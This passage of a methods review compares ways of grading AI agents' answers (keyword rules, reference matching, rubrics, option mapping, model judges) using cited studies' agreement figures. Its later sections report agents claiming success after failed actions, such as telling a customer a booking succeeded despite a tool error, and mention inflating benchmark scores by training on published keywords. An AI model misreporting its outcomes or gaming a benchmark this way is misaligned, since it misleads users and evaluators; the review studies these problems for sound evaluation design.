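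Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system and the difference between them, with intervals. This requires labelled answers from every system, which removes much of the saving from automatic grading. If only a few answers can be labelled, the designer should prioritise the systems whose order matters most. Two systems can have the same *J* but different error rates, so similar values of *J* don't guarantee a fair comparison. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

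### Expert reviews of agent runs

Rule-based graders for agents show the same reversal. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, collected 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks and had six experts decide whether each run succeeded. A second annotator regraded GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, the set of simulated websites, and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

Across the benchmarks, the official rules had a precision of 83.8%, so about 16% of the runs they passed were failures according to the experts. Their recall was 55.9%, so they failed about 44% of the runs that the experts judged successful. In one WebArena task, the agent had to find the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The rule required the answer to be exactly "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence naming the park, which a keyword search would have passed.

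| Agent on WebArena | Success according to experts | Success according to rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The rules ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts judged GPT-4o more successful by 9 points. The rules also understated Claude's success rate by 24 points and Llama's by only 4. Llama had so few correct runs that false rejects could not lower its rate as much.

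This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhu and colleagues that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4–5.2%. The published percentages in *AgentRewardBench* work out to these counts for WebArena:

| | Experts: success | Experts: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules pass | 64 | 17 | 81 |
| Rules fail | 55 | 174 | 229 |
| Total | 119 | 191 | 310 |

The 17 false accepts alone would raise the success rate by 5.5 points, close to the top of the range that Zhu and colleagues report. The 55 false rejects lower it by 17.7 points, so the grader understates the success rate by about 12 points overall. Zhu and colleagues looked for faults that let failed runs pass, while Lù and colleagues counted errors in both directions.

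The exact sizes are less certain. Lù and colleagues took a limited number of tasks for each combination of website and grading method, so their mix of tasks differs from the full benchmark's. Some of the rules also check the state of a web page instead of an answer's text.

### Tests of word-overlap graders

Qaviar, a word-overlap program by Breck and colleagues, is the oldest grader that closely resembles the keyword rule, and it also has the largest comparison with human judges. It stems words and ignores common ones such as "the". In 1999, assessors for TREC, the question-answering evaluation, judged 37,927 short answers from 41 runs, and Breck and colleagues then graded the same answers with Qaviar. The kappas and most of the other figures here come from their published counts.

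| Rule | Agreement with assessors | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Kappa | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25% of words | 93.4% | 6.6% | 6.4% | 0.77 | 19.8% |
| More than 50% of words | 95.1% | 2.3% | 19.4% | 0.81 | 14.2% |
| Reject everything | 84.8% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The assessors passed 15.2% of the answers. The stricter rule came closer to that figure, even though it rejected almost a fifth of the correct answers, because its false rejects and false accepts nearly cancelled out.

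A rule of *at least* 50% would fall between the first two rows. The keys averaged 2.2 content words, so exact halves were probably common. Only about a third of the answers with more than 25% and up to 50% of the words were correct. The choice between "at least 50%" and "more than 50%" therefore mattered more here than such a small change in the threshold would suggest.

Qaviar's ranking of 41 runs was close to the official ranking. It reversed about 33 of the 820 pairs, while a single human assessor reversed about 18 on average. Breck and colleagues also examined 72 disagreements between Qaviar and the assessors from a random sample. They blamed Qaviar for 38, half of which involved numbers, and the assessors for 7. The other 27 were hard to decide. In one, the question asked who fired a council employee, and the answer mentioned "Henderson's top assistant" but never identified Henderson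 as the person responsible.

These results probably overstate how well a keyword grader would do on agents' answers. The annotator who wrote the key had seen the systems' answers and knew which ones the assessors had accepted. The answers were also much shorter than an agent's report, with a maximum of 250 bytes (about 40 words), and most contained either all the words in the key or none.

The exam-script system by Al Mahmud and colleagues offers weaker evidence. They compared its marks with those of ten teachers on 100 students' answers, and reported a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.81. But the system gives a mark rather than a pass or fail, and they don't say how close a mark had to be to count as correct, or how well the teachers agreed with each other. In the published example, the "keywords" are just words counted on a Wikipedia page. The printed formula adds marks for spelling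 and grammar mistakes, presumably by accident, so it isn't clear what the program computed.

Ibrahim checked the two-shared-words rule for software requirements against expert labels for three projects and found a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.89. Ibrahim also reports a kappa of 0.84 from a second researcher who labelled 30 decisions. That researcher applied the keyword rule too, so the kappa shows that people can apply the rule consistently but doesn't test whether its verdicts are right.

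#### ListQA

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, provides the most useful recent comparison. People graded 3,313 items from lists written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.5 122B. *ListQA* compares their grades with those of a model judge and of a rule that accepts an item if its word overlap with the matching reference item is at least 0.5.

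| Grader | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 92.8% | 0.793 |
| Word overlap of at least 0.5 | 89.3% | 0.735 |

The judge made about 240 errors and the overlap rule about 355. That is a respectable result for a rule that needs almost no compute, but the items are mostly short names, dates and titles, which people seldom paraphrase. An explanation of an outage would be much harder to grade by keyword overlap.

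Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran don't report the overlap rule's false accepts and false rejects separately. But agreement and kappa together determine the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each grader marks items correct. The published figures fit only if the rule accepted around 30% of the items and people accepted about a quarter or slightly less, so most of the rule's errors were false accepts. Many items include details such as a stadium's city and capacity, and an item with one wrong detail can still share most of its words with the reference.

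#### What remains untested

None of these studies tests the exact combination of expert keywords, a synonym list and a 50% pass threshold, and published tests of it are hard to find. ClinicalBench reported a kappa of only 0.18 between a physician and the keyword program. It used shared word lists, and many of its reference answers were faulty.

| Study | Main differences from the 50% keyword rule |
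|---|---|
| Breck and colleagues | Counts every content word in the key; very short answers |
| Al Mahmud and colleagues | Takes words from Wikipedia; gives a mark, not a verdict |
| Ibrahim | Requires a fixed number of shared words; doesn't grade answers to questions |
| Lù and colleagues | Mixes text rules with checks of web pages; no coverage threshold |
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | Counts every word in the reference, and extra words lower the score; short list items |

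The kappas range from 0.18 to 0.81, and the main direction of error varies between studies, so a designer can't rely on an error rate from any of them. If two experts each graded the same 200 answers at three minutes per answer, they would need about 20 hours in total, which is modest compared with the work of building a benchmark.

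## Choosing between keywords, a rubric and a model judge

A designer who has 200 expert-graded answers can run other graders on them too and see whether keywords are worth keeping. There are three main alternatives, all of which use a model judge:

- In reference matching, the judge decides whether the agent's answer means the same as a reference answer.
- In rubric grading, the judge goes through a list of claims and decides whether the answer makes each one.
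- In option mapping, the judge decides which of several fixed options the answer corresponds to. The agent never sees the options.

For the checkout question, the reference could be "The new release never returned its database connections, so the pool ran out and requests timed out." The rubric could split this into four claims: a new release caused the failure, it didn't return its connections, the pool ran out, and requests timed out. The options could be a connection leak in the release, a burst of traffic, a network fault, a failure at the payment provider, and "none of the above".

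The table applies each method to the seven answers from earlier sections. The keyword verdicts come from applying the rule with the original four-keyword list. The other columns give the verdicts a careful judge should reach, not measured results.

| Answer | In truth | Keywords | Reference match | Rubric claims met | Option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the release leaked connections | correct | 4/4, passes | yes | 4/4 | leak |
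| B: the same in other words | correct | 0/4, fails | yes | 4/4 | leak |
| C: a network fault | wrong | 3/4, passes | no | 1/4 | network |
| D: a burst of traffic | wrong | 3/4, passes | no | 2/4 | traffic |
| E: the payment provider | wrong | 0/4, fails | no | 0/4 | payment provider |
| F: the latest version held on to connections | correct | 0/4, fails | yes | 3/4 | leak |
| G: a list of five possible causes | wrong | 4/4, passes | depends on the instructions | 0/4 | none |

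Keyword grading gets only A and E right. But D would pass the rubric at a 50% threshold, because it meets half of the claims by correctly stating that the pool ran out and requests timed out. A rubric therefore needs compulsory claims, just as a keyword list needs compulsory keywords. In this example, the compulsory claims would be the first two, which together state the cause.

| Method | What the designer has to supply | Cost per answer | Typical errors |
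|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | keywords, synonyms, threshold | almost nothing | rejects new wordings; accepts denials and lists of guesses |
| Reference match | reference answer, prompt | one short model call | rejects valid answers that differ from the reference; may accept hedges |
| Rubric | claims, compulsory claims, threshold, prompt | one longer call, or one call per claim | credits vague statements; misjudges items about mistakes |
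| Option mapping | correct option, plausible wrong ones, prompt | one short model call | maps an incomplete answer to the nearest option |

### Matching an answer to a reference

A model judge is much more accurate when it has a reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, took multiple-choice questions, removed the options and had models answer in their own words. A second model decided whether each answer matched the correct option. They used Scott's π to measure agreement between graders. It is like kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two graders' average pass rate instead of their separate rates.

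They first used hard mathematics problems, because a program can reliably check free-form answers to them. The table shows how well other grading methods agreed with that program.

| Way of grading | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as judge, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Model under test accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
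| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A model with 1.7 billion parameters graded answers better with the reference answer than a model with 671 billion did without it. Comparing two answers is usually easier than solving the problem. The fourth method gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often marked different answers as right.

The researchers then had people grade 800 answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers advanced science. When given a reference answer, recent DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Without one, more than 80% of the errors made by DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini came from accepting wrong answers.

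Model rankings also changed when answer matching replaced multiple choice. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond, while several small proprietary chat models rose. Rankings stayed very similar when the researchers changed the model that did the matching. These results don't show how rankings would change if answer matching replaced keyword grading.

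These results apply to questions with one correct answer, which may be phrased in different ways. Removing all other questions cut the datasets by more than half. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test vague answers or lists of guesses like G, so a designer should include some in the validation sample and tell the judge how to treat them.

### Combining keywords with a meaning score

A cheaper way to accept paraphrases is to add a measure of meaning to the keyword check. Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SMILE*, use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small language model first expands each short reference into a sentence. For example, "8" becomes "The conversion rate of an event is 8". Apart from a constant factor, the score is

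0.3 × meaning score + 0.7 × keyword score.

The meaning score compares the whole answer with the expanded reference. The keyword score is the average of an exact-match score (1 if the original reference appears in the answer, 0 otherwise) and the similarity between the reference and the closest phrase in the answer. "Kitten" can therefore earn partial credit when the reference is "cat".

Four of the researchers graded 225 answers to questions about texts, images and videos. Their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. The table shows how closely three automatic graders agreed with them, using Pearson correlation for the scores and Kendall's tau for the ranking of the answers.

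| Grader | Pearson, short references | Pearson, expanded references | Kendall, short references | Kendall, expanded references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the reference in the answer | 0.590 | 0.161 | 0.583 | 0.161 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.683 | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.638 |
| SMILE | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

SMILE clearly improved on plain search. Its lead over GPT-4o in Pearson correlation nearly disappeared when GPT-4o also received the expanded references. On QA-Eval, a set of about 10,000 human-graded answers, SMILE scored 0.816 and GPT-4o scored 0.821 when prompted to extract the short answer first.

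It isn't clear whether SMILE's keyword score or its sentence score matters more. Kendre and colleagues write that removing the keyword score hurts performance most, but in their table this lowers the overall correlation only from 0.790 to 0.782, while removing the sentence score lowers it to 0.415. The table's row labels may be swapped, since in a separate test results got worse as the sentence score was given more weight.

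SMILE suits developers who need to grade often. Grading one version of a video model on one benchmark cost about $12 with GPT-4o and almost nothing with SMILE. But Kendre and colleagues tested it only on short factual questions. Answers C and D discuss the same components as the correct explanation, so they would probably get high meaning scores too.

### Mapping an answer to fixed options

In *IntrAgent*, Ma, Rao and colleagues (2026) use option mapping to test how well agents find information in scientific papers. Each of their 315 questions has six options, including "All of the above" and "None of the above". The agent writes a short answer without seeing the options, and GPT-4.1 maps it to one of them. The agent therefore can't just recognize the right option, as models could when Epstein converted some AusClinBench questions to multiple choice.

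Domain experts matched the answers to 65 physics questions to answer options by hand. GPT-4.1 agreed with them on whether the answer was correct for all 65 answers from the researchers' own agent and for 61 from a simpler retrieval system. The reported 63 of 65 is the average of the two. The judge and the expert could choose different wrong options and still count as agreeing.

Despite this strong agreement, changing the judge reversed which model scored higher. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the agent scored 75.4% when it ran on GPT-4o and 72.3% when it ran on DeepSeek-R1. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the same answers scored 67.7% and 76.9%, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 may have favoured its own answers, although 65 questions are too few to be sure.

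The judge chooses "None of the above" when an answer fits none of the other options, but on some questions this is also the correct choice, so an agent that invents an unlisted answer to one of them would pass. A separate label such as "no match", which never counts as correct, would prevent this.

### How reliable is rubric grading?

Rubrics suit long answers with several necessary parts, but experts may disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can analyse a military planning problem from ten to twelve documents. It has ten scenarios and 1,257 pass/fail criteria. A GPT-5.6 judge grades each analysis against the criteria without seeing the documents.

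Four trained planners independently graded the same 190 criterion verdicts. The judge's kappa with their majority verdict was 0.54, while the average kappa between pairs of planners was 0.43. This doesn't show that the judge was better than a planner, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with than one person. The 0.54 also excludes 26 hard cases on which the planners split two against two.

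The same study also makes fairer comparisons:

| Compared with | Judge's kappa | Planner's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the other planners, on average | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| The majority of the other three planners | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| The majority of all four, without ties | 0.54 | not comparable |

The judge did slightly worse than a typical planner in both of the fairer comparisons, and even that result depends on the choice of judge. Against the four-planner majority, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.43 and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.34, and neither met the researchers' requirements for use. But the three judges ranked models similarly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94.

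Agreement was lowest on criteria that describe a mistake, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The judge's kappa with the majority was 0.37 for harmful mistakes and 0.21 for critical ones. For these criteria, "pass" meant the mistake was present, which confused the graders. A criterion about answer C would be clearer as a question: "Does the answer blame anything other than the release?"

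Longer answers can also score higher under a rubric. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues limit each analysis to 3,000 words. Without this limit, the rank correlation between the average length of a model's analyses and its score rose from 0.26 to 0.70.

A designer also has to decide whether to show the judge the whole rubric or one criterion at a time. In the RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five grading methods on student essays, responses to harmful requests, biology answers and logs of agents ordering DNA. Experts had marked all of this material. Giving the judge the original rubric in one call usually worked best. The alternatives included having a model rewrite the rubric or split it into weighted parts, and tuning the prompt automatically.

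The next table gives the average gap between the judge's mark and the experts' mark, as a percentage of the scale.

| Judge | Biology, whole rubric | Biology, one item at a time | DNA orders, whole rubric | DNA orders, one item at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
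| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

On the biology answers, which had up to 22 items each, separate calls helped the three smaller models. The set has only 48 answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance, and all five models are now old. The results support trying the whole rubric in one call first, then testing separate calls if the judge is small or the list is long.

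Three nonexperts who marked the same biology answers had an average error of 18.7%. GPT-4.1's average error was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for individual graders. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the nonexperts. Average error on a scale is a poor guide to pass/fail accuracy, though, because a small error can change the verdict on an answer close to the threshold.

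### Model judges can make the same mistakes

A model judge can also give credit for vocabulary. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had Claude Opus 4.6 grade handwritten exams from a computer graphics course. Two questions were about how the grey levels in an image control a material's appearance. In five cases, the grader gave credit to answers that used words such as "smooth", "rough" and "map" but didn't explain the mechanism. AlGhamdi calls this "keyword matching without conceptual depth".

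Another pair of questions asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice about refresh rates and frame rates. The grader tended to reward correct definitions of the terms even when the student hadn't addressed the advice. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.26 and 0.15 on these questions, although the correlation for whole exams was 0.97.

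The grader was also consistent but inaccurate. When it graded 15 exams twice, a week apart, the two sets of totals had an agreement of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but they were too generous by an average of 1.18 and 1.37 marks out of 20. AlGhamdi was the only human grader and revised some of the human and machine grades after comparing them, which probably makes the agreement on the main sample look better than it was.

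A confident report can mislead judges of agent runs. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on runs whose true outcome was known from the state of the environment. In one run, the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and a judge with a general rubric passed the run.

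The researchers then improved the rubric automatically, using runs with known outcomes. The table shows how many failed runs the judge passed with each rubric.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Passed with general rubric | Passed with improved rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | 52 | 9 | 6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47 | 23 | 22 |

The improvement on τ-bench rests on three runs, and the difference in overall agreement was not statistically significant. With either rubric, the judge passed only two of the ten successful τ-bench runs. Youden's *J* was therefore low, at 0.03 with the general rubric and 0.08 with the improved one, which means the judge could barely distinguish success from failure.

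Larger judges have trouble with such reports too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell real successes from failures that the agent had reported as successes. On τ²-bench, no set-up scored above 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when the judge had the full task specification.

Some failures don't show in the final answer. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a test that inserted faults into successful customer-service runs. A judge given only the request and the final reply flagged 34–76% of the runs with faults that hadn't changed the reply, but it flagged the original, fault-free runs equally often because the text was identical. A keyword grader has the same limitation. If the task is to change something, such as a booking, the benchmark should check the booking itself.

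### The case for keywords

One advantage of keyword grading over even a good model judge is that the same code and lists always give an answer the same verdict. A company that hosts a judge model may change or withdraw it, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores exactly. A designer can reduce this risk by using a judge with downloadable weights and saving a copy. Chandak and colleagues found that small models of this kind were already good at matching answers.

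Keyword verdicts are also easy to inspect. A reader who disagrees with one can see which keyword was missing, add a synonym and regrade every answer in seconds. A model judge can write a reason for its verdict, but changing its prompt to fix one mistake may change other verdicts, so they need to be checked again.

Keyword grading costs almost nothing to run, which matters when a developer tests hundreds of versions of an agent, but it takes more work to set up than reference matching. Both methods need an expert to write a reference answer, and keyword grading also needs synonyms, trial runs and a threshold. Reference matching may well cost less overall on a benchmark with only a few hundred answers to grade.

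### A decision procedure

A designer can choose a method for each type of question, since one benchmark may need several.

1. If success depends on what the agent did, check the result of the action. Use text grading only for the part of the task that asks for an answer.
2. If the correct answer is a name, number, code or fixed term that wrong answers rarely contain, use keywords. On ListQA's short items, a model judge was only a little more accurate than word overlap.
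3. If there is one correct answer but many ways to word it, use reference matching.
4. If the answer needs several parts, use a rubric with compulsory claims, and start with one call for the whole rubric.
5. If several different answers are valid and the expert can list them, give the judge all of them as references or use hidden options. If the expert can't list them, have people grade the answers.
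6. Test the chosen method and a cheaper one on the same expert-graded answers. Keep the cheaper one if its false accepts and false rejects are about as rare for every system.

Keyword grading is a poor choice when plausible wrong answers use the same words as correct ones, as on the checkout question. It also works badly when the correct answer is a denial, a comparison or an admission that the information doesn't exist. Keyword scores used as a training reward need a separate check that the answer is correct.

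Keywords can still save money as a first filter before a model judge. The next table uses the earlier model with four keywords, which appear with probability 0.7 in correct answers and 0.3 in wrong ones. It assumes that 40% of answers are correct and that the judge passes 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, whatever keywords they contain.

| Method | Answers the judge grades | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
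|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone, at least two hits | 0% | 92% | 35% |
| Judge grades answers with at least two hits | 58% | 87% | 2% |
| Judge grades answers with at least one hit | 85% | 94% | 4% |
| Judge grades only answers with fewer than two hits | 42% | over 99% | 38% |
| Judge grades everything | 100% | 95% | 5% |

Sending the judge only the answers that fail the keyword check recovers correct paraphrases but leaves all the keyword grader's false accepts. If the judge instead gets only the answers that pass, it removes nearly all the false accepts, but some correct answers fail the check and never reach it. A keyword check used this way should therefore have a low threshold and a broad synonym list. A loose synonym such as "update" for *release* does little harm, because the judge can still reject E.

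Even a loose keyword filter can discard correct answers. Answer F still has no hits with the loose synonyms, so it would never reach the judge. The designer should have the judge grade a random sample of the filtered-out answers. If more than a few are correct, the filter discards too many correct answers to justify the savings.

### What a benchmark paper should publish

Other researchers can check and reuse a keyword grader only if they have all its parts. A paper should publish:

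- the questions, reference answers and keyword lists, with any compulsory keywords marked, and a dated copy of the data behind them;
- the full synonym list, the rule for adding entries, and every system's score with and without synonyms;
- the threshold, whether an exact match with it passes, and the number of answers with each number of hits;
- the grading code, including the steps that clean the text, and the scores of trivial agents that do nothing or output all their data;
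- every answer with its keyword hits, so that others can apply a different list or threshold;
- the expert-graded sample, including how the designer chose it, the instructions, each expert's original grades, and the false accepts and false rejects for each system.

If a model judge grades any of the answers, the paper should also report the judge's exact version, settings and prompt, every verdict, and the ranking produced by a second judge from another company. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues come close to this standard for a rubric, releasing their documents, criteria, prompts, scoring code and graded analyses, with a verdict on each criterion.

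Publishing the keywords lets developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. A designer can check for this by keeping some questions private. If an agent does much better on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, the published lists probably raised its public score.
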